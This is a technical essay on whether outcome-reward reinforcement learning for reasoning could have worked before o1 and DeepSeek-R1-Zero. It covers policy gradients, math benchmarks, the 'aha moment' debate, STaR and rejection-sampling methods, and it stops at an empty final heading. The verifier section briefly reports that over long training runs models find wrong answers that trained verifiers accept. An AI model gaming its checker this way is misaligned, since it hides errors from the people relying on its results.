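# Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning could have worked years before 2024

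## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a language model to solve problems. The model attempts a problem that has a known answer and writes out its working. A program checks the final answer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to right answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this type, o1, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and, unlike OpenAI, described how it had trained the model.

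OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 12% for OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Little of DeepSeek's method was new. DeepSeek took a model that could predict text, had it answer each question sixteen times, checked the answers with fixed rules, and adjusted the model to make the answers that passed more likely. Williams had published the core of the update three decades earlier, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Large collections of competition and school mathematics problems with checkable answers appeared in 2021, and researchers had been publishing close relatives of the whole procedure since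 2017. So either some component was missing until about 2024, or all the components were available and nobody combined them at sufficient scale.

### What the training consists of

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

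A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has written down a partial result can use it in the next step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that sufficiently large models write such chains when the prompt contains a few worked examples, with no further training. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy on school word problems from 16% to 47%.

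Writing out steps did not always help, though. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported that a model of 6 billion parameters, trained on school problems, got 20.6% when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it answered directly. But *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that models did worse on competition problems when they wrote a solution first, probably because the steps were wrong so often that they led to wrong answers. Training with a reward for right answers has to start from the chains of thought that the model already writes, so it has little to reinforce if most of them are useless.

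A *rollout* is one complete answer, reasoning included, that the model samples during training. The *verifier* checks whether each answer is right, and the *pass rate* on a problem is the share of sampled answers that are. For R1-Zero's mathematics questions, the verifier was a rule that found the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known one. For programming questions, it was a compiler and a set of test cases. A verifier can also be a second trained model. Cobbe and colleagues built one in 2021 and used it to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions to each problem, which improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. DeepSeek avoided trained verifiers for reasoning tasks because, over a long run of reinforcement learning, the model tends to find wrong answers that they accept.

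An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. R1-Zero's reward came very close to this. It also had a component for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Chat assistants are trained differently. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that people rank answers, a reward model learns to imitate the rankings, and the assistant is trained on that model's scores. An outcome reward needs no such model, but it is coarse, since some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still get the full reward.

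### The update rule

Policy-gradient training converts rewards into changes in the model. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the update for a language model's whole output as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[(R(y,x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a rollout written in reply by the model with parameters $\theta$, $R$ is the rollout's reward, and $b$ is the baseline, roughly the expected reward. The term $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that exact rollout, and moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm makes the rollout more probable. The update therefore raises a rollout's probability if its reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below, in proportion to the difference.

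Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, subtracting it gives each right answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With only one right answer, the weights are about +0.94 and −0.06. If all sixteen answers are wrong, or all are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Much of the argument about whether early base models were strong enough depends on this arithmetic. A model with a pass rate of one in a thousand has about a 1.6% chance of at least one success in sixteen tries, so nearly all of its samples contribute nothing to training.

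Subtracting the baseline does not distort the update on average. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the model's own outputs is zero, and so is any fixed multiple of it. A good baseline reduces the noise. (Strictly, $b$ must not depend on the rollout it applies to. Averaging over a group of sixteen that includes the rollout itself breaks that condition, but only shrinks the expected update by a sixteenth.)

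Williams proved that updates of this form move, on average, in a direction that raises expected reward. He also extended the rule to a network that acts for many steps and receives one reward at the end, as when a language model is rewarded only after finishing its output. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward applies equally to every token in the chain of thought, whether or not it helped. Only averaging over many sampled rollouts separates the useful steps from the rest.

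The usual unit for that work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. GPT-3's training on roughly 300 billion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. These counts make models from different years comparable, but they do not convert directly into money or time, because chips improve and usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training a model.

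### Three mathematics tests

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains 8,500 math word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one of the printed examples, Tina buys three twelve-packs of soda for a party where three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 sodas in total, so 14 are left over. The published solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gives 11, so a verifier using it as the reference would mark a correct answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors.

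MATH, released by Hendrycks and colleagues earlier the same year, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Every solution ends with its answer in a marked box, and formatting rules let a program compare answers directly. GPT-3 scored 5.2%. University students, each given an hour for twenty of the problems, scored from 40%, for one who dislikes mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Extrapolating from the models of the day, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. GPT-4o, without o1's training, scored 60.3% by September 2024, so the extrapolation had failed before reasoning models arrived.

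The third test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, AIME, a contest of fifteen questions in three hours. The Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one of its earlier contests and the top 5% on another. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which suits an automatic checker very well: comparing two integers is trivial, and a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand. The drawback is size. One question is worth almost seven percentage points on a single paper, and even the two 2024 papers together have only thirty. OpenAI used AIME for o1 because, it wrote, leading models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that those tests no longer told them apart. (With GPT-4o at 60.3%, that was truer of GSM8K than of MATH.)

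### What "worked" means, and by when

The claim that this training "could have worked" earlier can mean three different things. The most modest is a *narrow gain*, in which a model trained with outcome rewards scores higher on problems like the ones it trained on. A much stronger claim is a *reasoning jump* like R1-Zero's, in which the model learns to write long chains of thought, checks and revises its own work, and scores several times higher on hard problems. The third is a *broadly useful frontier model*, one that people would choose over the best alternatives for general work.

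R1-Zero made a reasoning jump without becoming a useful general product. It matched or beat the later DeepSeek-R1 on some science and mathematics tests, but it followed only 46.6% of the instructions in a test called IFEval, against 83.3% for R1. On AlpacaEval, which compares general-purpose answers, its win rate was 24.7%, against 87.6% for R1. DeepSeek closed the gap with thousands of example conversations, further rounds of imitation training, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Repeating the jump on a small model today does not produce a frontier product. Showing that a narrow gain was possible in 2021 is also not enough to show that a reasoning jump was possible then.

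"Earlier" needs the same care, because who could have run the experiment changed with time:

- In 2020 GPT-3 existed, and OpenAI had full access to it. If GPT-3 was good enough, then the method was available almost from the start of the large-model era.
- In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which it released only in March 2023. For those months a much stronger starting point existed, and almost nobody outside the company could use it.
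- During 2023 Meta and others released strong models whose parameters anyone could download, among them Llama 2 in July. From then on a university group could have tried the recipe without a frontier laboratory's permission, if it could afford the sampling.

### The candidate explanations

Six explanations for the delay recur, and they don't exclude one another.

- Base models were too weak. If the pass rate on worthwhile problems was close to zero, outcome rewards had nothing to reinforce. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the poor record of simple policy gradients on language to weak or random starting models, though their own experiments concern human preferences and not mathematics.
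- Verifiers were missing. Training needs many problems of suitable difficulty with answers a program can check, and MATH and GSM8K offer only about 15,000 training problems between them.
- The right algorithm was missing. DeepSeek used GRPO, a method from 2024 that compares several answers to one question and dispenses with the second network that the older standard, PPO, trains to predict reward.
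- Outputs were too short and sampling too slow. R1-Zero's rollouts could run to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, where GPT-3 could handle 2,048 in total, the question included.
- The training cost too much for the chips and budgets of the time.
- People overlooked it, or tried it half-heartedly and moved on to making base models bigger.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out depends more on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power than on the algorithm. The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about applying this conclusion to 2020. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on web data that by then included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. An older base model of the same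 size would have seen far less such text, and its chains of thought might have been worse as a result.

Neglect is the hardest of the six explanations to establish, because it is mostly what remains after the others are ruled out. The idea was not obscure. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a 2020 proposal by McAllester for theorem provers that improve themselves without limit by bootstrapping, and they explicitly call for new algorithms.

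The answer bears on *algorithmic overhang*, the AI forecasting term for capability that existing hardware and models could deliver once someone finds the right method. If weak base models or high cost held reasoning models back, there was little overhang, the models arrived roughly when computing power allowed, and tracking FLOP gives fair warning of the next such jump. If the obstacle was a missing trick or neglect, the capability sat unused, and today's models may hold more of the same, which a single group could release without buying more chips. Measured up to o1's announcement, the overhang lasted a little over four years if GPT-3 was enough, about two years if it took GPT-4, and fourteen months if it took something like Llama 2.

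## What o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero achieved

### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI's blog post announcing o1 describes the method in only a few sentences, and most of the rest is test scores. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and it called the training process highly data-efficient. During training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when the current one was failing.

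o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 questions (74%) on the 2024 AIME exams, writing one answer per question. The post gives two figures for GPT-4o, 12% (1.8 questions) in the text and 9.3% in the table at the end. Both are far below o1's score, so the discrepancy hardly matters, but 9.3% is the figure to compare with the voting result below.

o1 also outperformed GPT-4o outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, and scored higher than the PhD holders OpenAI recruited for comparison. Most of the gain came from physics (59.5% to 92.8%) and chemistry, while biology rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1's rating of 1673 put it in the 89th percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o's 808 put it in the 11th. On MMLU,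 a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the score rose from 88.0% to 90.8%, though there was less room to improve. When people compared answers to open-ended prompts without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing and language tasks.

OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for training and, separately, for answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so steady gains came from multiplying the compute. Each further fixed addition would have raised accuracy by less.

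OpenAI's post includes a partial test of whether o1 did better simply because it used more compute per question. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers from GPT-4o for each AIME question and took the most common one, the score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, or about one more question out of thirty. A single answer from o1 scored 74.4%. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. If a model reaches the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples make the wrong result more certain. Because o1 was usually right, voting over 64 answers raised its score to 83.3%, and picking the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

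This shows that repeating GPT-4o's ordinary attempts could not have produced o1's score. It does not rule out that GPT-4o could have reached that score some other way with the same compute, because OpenAI did not publish the length of o1's answers, and a good verifier can pick out a correct answer that voting would miss.

The post leaves out almost everything another laboratory would have needed to copy the result. OpenAI did not name the base model, describe the training problems or say how much compute it used. It also did not say whether it computed the reward by checking final answers, scoring individual steps with a trained model, or both. A trained verifier would have been a reasonable guess, because OpenAI had used a learned scoring function to rank the 1,000 samples. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them summaries instead, citing user experience, competitive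 advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning later.

### The R1-Zero run, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* gives most of these missing details for DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Laboratories normally apply supervised fine-tuning next, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human solutions, which often leave out explicit checking, would narrow the range of strategies the model tried.

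Training then repeated one loop:

1. DeepSeek placed each question in a fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with a pair of tags around each part, and it contains no advice on how to reason.
2. The model wrote sixteen answers to the question.
3. Programs scored the answers, giving correctness and use of the tags equal weight. Once nearly all answers have the tags, the format reward is the same for all sixteen and cancels against the group average, which leaves correctness as the only thing that separates one answer from another.
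4. GRPO adjusted the model using 32 questions, and so 512 answers, per step. To save time DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at once and used them for sixteen steps before sampling again.
5. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model could move a long way.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek puts this at 1.6 passes over the training questions. (That implies roughly 208,000 questions, while the reasoning questions it lists add up to fewer than 90,000, so one of these figures must mean something slightly different from what it appears to.)

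With one answer per question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote raised the final figure to 86.7%. DeepSeek also broke down the MATH results by difficulty, and most of the improvement was on the harder problems. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while level 4 rose from about 78% to 95% and level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. The base model could therefore solve about half of the hardest MATH problems before reinforcement learning began, whereas GPT-3 scored 5.2% on the whole test.

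R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, with a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the average correct answer to 500 MATH questions grew from 621 characters in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero.

The starting figure of 15.6% makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. A base model may continue a question with something other than an answer, so its score depends partly on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model from Alibaba, scored 69.0% on 500 MATH problems when it was given only the question, and 0.0% when they wrapped the question in DeepSeek's template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered more often with the template, so it did not have that particular problem. But DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same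 base by conventional training, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. The model trained with outcome rewards scored roughly twice that, which is a very large gain on a test this hard, though smaller than the fivefold gain over the starting figure.

Memorisation is another worry, since AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek-V3-Base's data ends in July 2024. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, about six million documents in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that paraphrases could remain. CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad held after the cutoff, is better evidence. R1-Zero scored 88.1% there and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%, so the score still doubled on problems the base model could not have seen.

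### R1 is a different model

The model that most people used in early 2025 was DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek built it differently. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage:

| Model | Training at this stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval win rate |
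|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand rewritten chains of thought | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 answers, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 62.1% |
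| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The later stages raised the AIME score by less than one question out of thirty, and the GPQA score fell. Programming and general helpfulness improved a great deal. R1-Zero is therefore the relevant model for judging whether the method could have worked earlier. It reached its mathematics score without example solutions written or selected for the purpose, and an experimenter in 2021 would not have needed the later stages to see the effect.

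Later models reach these scores with far fewer parameters. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured 95.8% for openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. R1-Zero, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, had scored 95.9%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got 96.4%. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the test cannot show how much the largest models have improved. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its API and marks o1 as deprecated.

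### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that R1-Zero had learned to reason is a single excerpt from the output of an intermediate version of the model. While solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model stopped and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek interpreted this as reinforcement learning producing a new way of reasoning unprompted.

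It supported this reading by counting reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", from a list drawn up by three people. During training, the model's use of these words rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that R1 is reconsidering something.

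Longer answers contain more of every word. By Liu and colleagues' figures, correct answers grew about eightfold in length, so if DeepSeek counted words per answer, length alone could account for the whole five- to sevenfold rise. The spikes in "wait" are harder to explain by length, since the word was almost absent at first, but they began at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

Some of the growth in length may itself be an artefact. GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction per token than a short wrong one, and the model drifts towards being wrong at length. Liu and colleagues removed the division when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its answers still grew longer as its reward rose, but far less wildly, and it did about as well on the tests. It's not obvious that this artefact mattered much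 for R1-Zero. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both in the base model and after training, where the bias should have widened the gap. (The comparison is rough, because after training the model fails on a different and harder set of questions.)

The base model already checked its own work before any reinforcement learning, which is stronger evidence against DeepSeek's interpretation. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and searched its answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". After using a second model to remove false matches, they still found a fair number. In one answer, about Pascal's triangle, the base model interrupted its calculation, wrote that it was overthinking and tried again. This fits how a policy gradient works, which can make rare self-checking common when it leads to right answers but can't reinforce a habit the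 model never shows.

The timing differed in other training runs, probably mainly because their starting models had different abilities. In the run that *SRPO* (2025) describes, the model did little checking at first, and then reflection and backtracking grew steadily. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports self-reflection and verification by step 10, and a slow rise in words like "check" over the next 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump.

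Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models wrote the word "wait" at different stages of training. In eighteen runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that almost never wrote the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens in all but one run. OLMo-3, an open model, began using the word earlier, in a stage of pre-training whose data included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then raised the word's frequency from about 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. The researchers also trained a small model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had vanished and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

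These results count strongly against using "wait" as a measure of whether the training worked. They are weaker evidence about R1-Zero, because none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and a model can check its work without using the word. The 42.9-point median also has the same problem with starting scores as R1-Zero's AIME curve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0% in Kou and colleagues' evaluation, but the same base model had already scored 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. Most of its gain could be the model recovering ability that a bad prompt had suppressed.

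The evidence on whether the checking improves answers is mixed. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from R1-Zero and compared those that contained self-reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. They point out that reflection might still have helped during training by making the model explore more. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found something similar in models that handle images. Qwen2.5-VL already used reflective phrases before reinforcement learning, and MM-EUREKA, a model trained with it, used them about twice as often. Accuracy on the answers containing these phrases fell from 20.17% to 18.68%.

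Kou and colleagues, however, ran a more direct test on OLMo-3. They gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, but only from 19.9% to 25.4% after a correct step. So in that model, at least, the word became a better signal of an error.

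A model trained in 2021 or 2022 would not have needed to write that it had an "aha moment" to count as a success. Higher scores on hard problems would have been enough, provided the experimenter compared them with the base model's scores under its best prompt. The base model's existing behavior matters more than an "aha moment". DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote chains of thought that solved hard problems, and it sometimes caught its own mistakes in them. Reinforcement learning only had to make such chains more frequent.

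## Training on a model's own correct answers: expert iteration, STaR and rejection sampling

Researchers can make a model's good answers more frequent without policy gradients, by collecting the answers that turn out right and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. They can use ordinary fine-tuning software for this. If the improved model then solves questions it used to fail, they can repeat the process. Several groups did this with language models between 2020 and 2023. All reported gains, but none were close to R1-Zero's.

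### Expert iteration, from Hex to formal proofs

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, set out expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a hexagonal grid. Their system has an apprentice, a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead, and an expert, a Monte Carlo tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before it moves. One round has four steps:

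1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. The network trains to reproduce those proportions.
4. The search uses the new network to decide which moves to explore, which makes the expert stronger.

The loop can continue because the trained network makes the search stronger. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the unguided search, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Anthony and colleagues also trained the same network with REINFORCE, Williams's policy-gradient rule, and expert iteration produced stronger players for the same number of network evaluations. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. DeepMind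 independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero and applied it to Go with about 100,000 times as much training computation.

Tree search works this well in Hex because a program can play any position to the end and see who won. Word problems have no comparable test, but formal mathematics comes close, because a proof is written as computer code and a small program checks every step. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, a prover with 774 million parameters built at OpenAI. For each open goal, GPT-f proposed 32 possible next steps, the checker discarded the invalid ones, and the search continued from the most probable.

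Two rounds of retraining GPT-f on the proofs it had found raised the share of held-out theorems it could prove only from 42.56% to 43.15%. When Polu and Sutskever also trained it to predict which goals its searches would prove, using the failed goals as negative examples, the share reached 47.21%.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran the loop for longer at OpenAI, with a model of the same size. Over eight rounds, the model's success rate on held-out library theorems, with one attempt each, rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The researchers also generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, graded by difficulty. The loop eventually proved six of the 800 in the hardest grade, while the same model, sampled repeatedly without retraining, proved none. The loop could therefore solve problems that were initially out of reach, provided that easier ones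 led up to them.

The benefit was smaller on competition problems. With 64 attempts per statement, the final model proved 36.6% of the test statements in the miniF2F benchmark, compared with 33.6% for the model that entered the loop. The full run used the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100, the leading AI chip of the time. Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that their models could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

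### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the idea to ordinary written reasoning. They replaced the tree search with the simplest possible expert, which is the model itself with its wrong answers removed. A *rationale* is their word for a chain of thought. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
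2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, prompt it again with the right answer marked as a hint. Keep the rationale if it now reaches that answer, and delete the hint from the stored example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and stop when the score no longer rises.

Without the hints, a question that the model never gets right would contribute nothing to training. Policy gradients have the same problem. The base model was GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters.

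| Task | GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to five digits | under 1% on two digits, near zero beyond | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA score nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. But random guessing gets one in five of those questions right, so some bad rationales must have passed the filter. GSM8K is the fairer test of reasoning, and 10.7% is a poor score even for 2022. The year before, Cobbe and colleagues had reached 20.6% by training a model of the same size on human-written solutions. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, because they supplied only 0.5% of the training data.

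Zelikman and colleagues took one answer per question, the model's most probable one. When they sampled more randomly to collect extra correct answers, those answers came with wrong reasoning more often, and the resulting models were worse. They also found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the training loop, even on addition.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST and Quiet-STaR

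By 2023 base models had improved and free sampling had become useful. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) reduced the loop to one round. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K and sampled 100 answers to each training question. They discarded answers with a wrong result or a wrong calculation, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the base model again on the human and sampled solutions.

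| Model | GSM8K score, human solutions only | With its own solutions added | Right answers per 100 samples | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The largest model gained nothing because it had nearly memorised the training questions, getting 89 answers in 100 right and writing almost the same solution each time. Training on solutions pooled from the four smaller models, about thirteen distinct ones per question, raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.3%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that pre-training a better base model mattered more than anything done afterwards. That was a natural conclusion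 in August 2023, when GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on GSM8K without this method.

ReST, short for Reinforced Self-Training, appeared the same month. Gulcehre and colleagues designed it for tasks such as machine translation, where the reward is a graded score. It samples a batch of outputs once and fine-tunes on that batch several times, raising the minimum score for keeping an output each time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, simplified this method into ReST-EM. Because its rewards are only 0 or 1, ReST-EM replaces the rising threshold with a filter that keeps only the outputs with a reward of 1. It also drops the human-written examples and restarts from the base model in every round, which preserved more of the model's ability on other tasks.

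"Beyond Human Data" sampled 32 solutions from PaLM 2, Google's main model family at the time, for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Over three rounds, the large version, PaLM 2-L, improved by 6.34 points to 41.9%, and a smaller version gained 5.94 points. Training on one model-written solution per question still gave better results than training on one human-written solution, perhaps because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write.

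The gain looks less impressive next to majority voting. Before this training, PaLM 2-L scored 44.02% by voting over 64 samples, while the trained model scored 41.9% with a single answer. By contrast, a single answer from o1 far outscored GPT-4o's majority vote. A score of 41.9% is also low by current standards, since a model with 7 billion parameters has come close to the maximum on a subset of the same test.

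*Quiet-STaR* (2024) dropped the questions and trained on ordinary web text. As *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explains, the model writes a thought of a short, fixed length after every token and learns to write thoughts that help it predict the text that follows. This needs no answer key, so training material is almost unlimited. But better prediction is a much weaker sign of good reasoning than a right answer to a hard problem, because most web text is easy to continue without reasoning.

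### How close this is to a policy gradient

Take a single question $x$. Let $C$ be the set of right answers to it, and let $p$ be the pass rate, which is the total probability that the model gives to answers in $C$. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the wrong answers drop out of the policy-gradient update, and what remains is

$$\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x,\; y \in C)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

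The average on the right covers only the model's own correct answers, so it is exactly the gradient for fine-tuning on those answers. For any one question, fine-tuning and the policy gradient therefore push the model in the same direction, but the policy gradient scales the push by the pass rate. Zelikman and colleagues note this connection and describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient.

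The pass rate $p$ affects only how much each question counts. If researchers keep every correct answer from a fixed number of samples, questions with high pass rates supply more examples, so the weighting by $p$ happens automatically. If they instead keep the same number of answers for every solved question, that weighting disappears. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, training then increases the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives more weight to questions the model rarely solves. ReST-EM falls in between because it keeps at most ten correct solutions out of 32 samples per question, so all questions with pass rates above roughly 31% count about the same.

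The identity is exact only for the model that generated the samples, so it becomes less accurate with each step of fine-tuning after the first. STaR departs from it slightly more because it uses the most probable answer instead of a random one. Even so, training a model on its own correct answers is a coarse form of reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, and people were doing this with language models in March 2022, two and a half years before o1.

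### Why the gains stayed small

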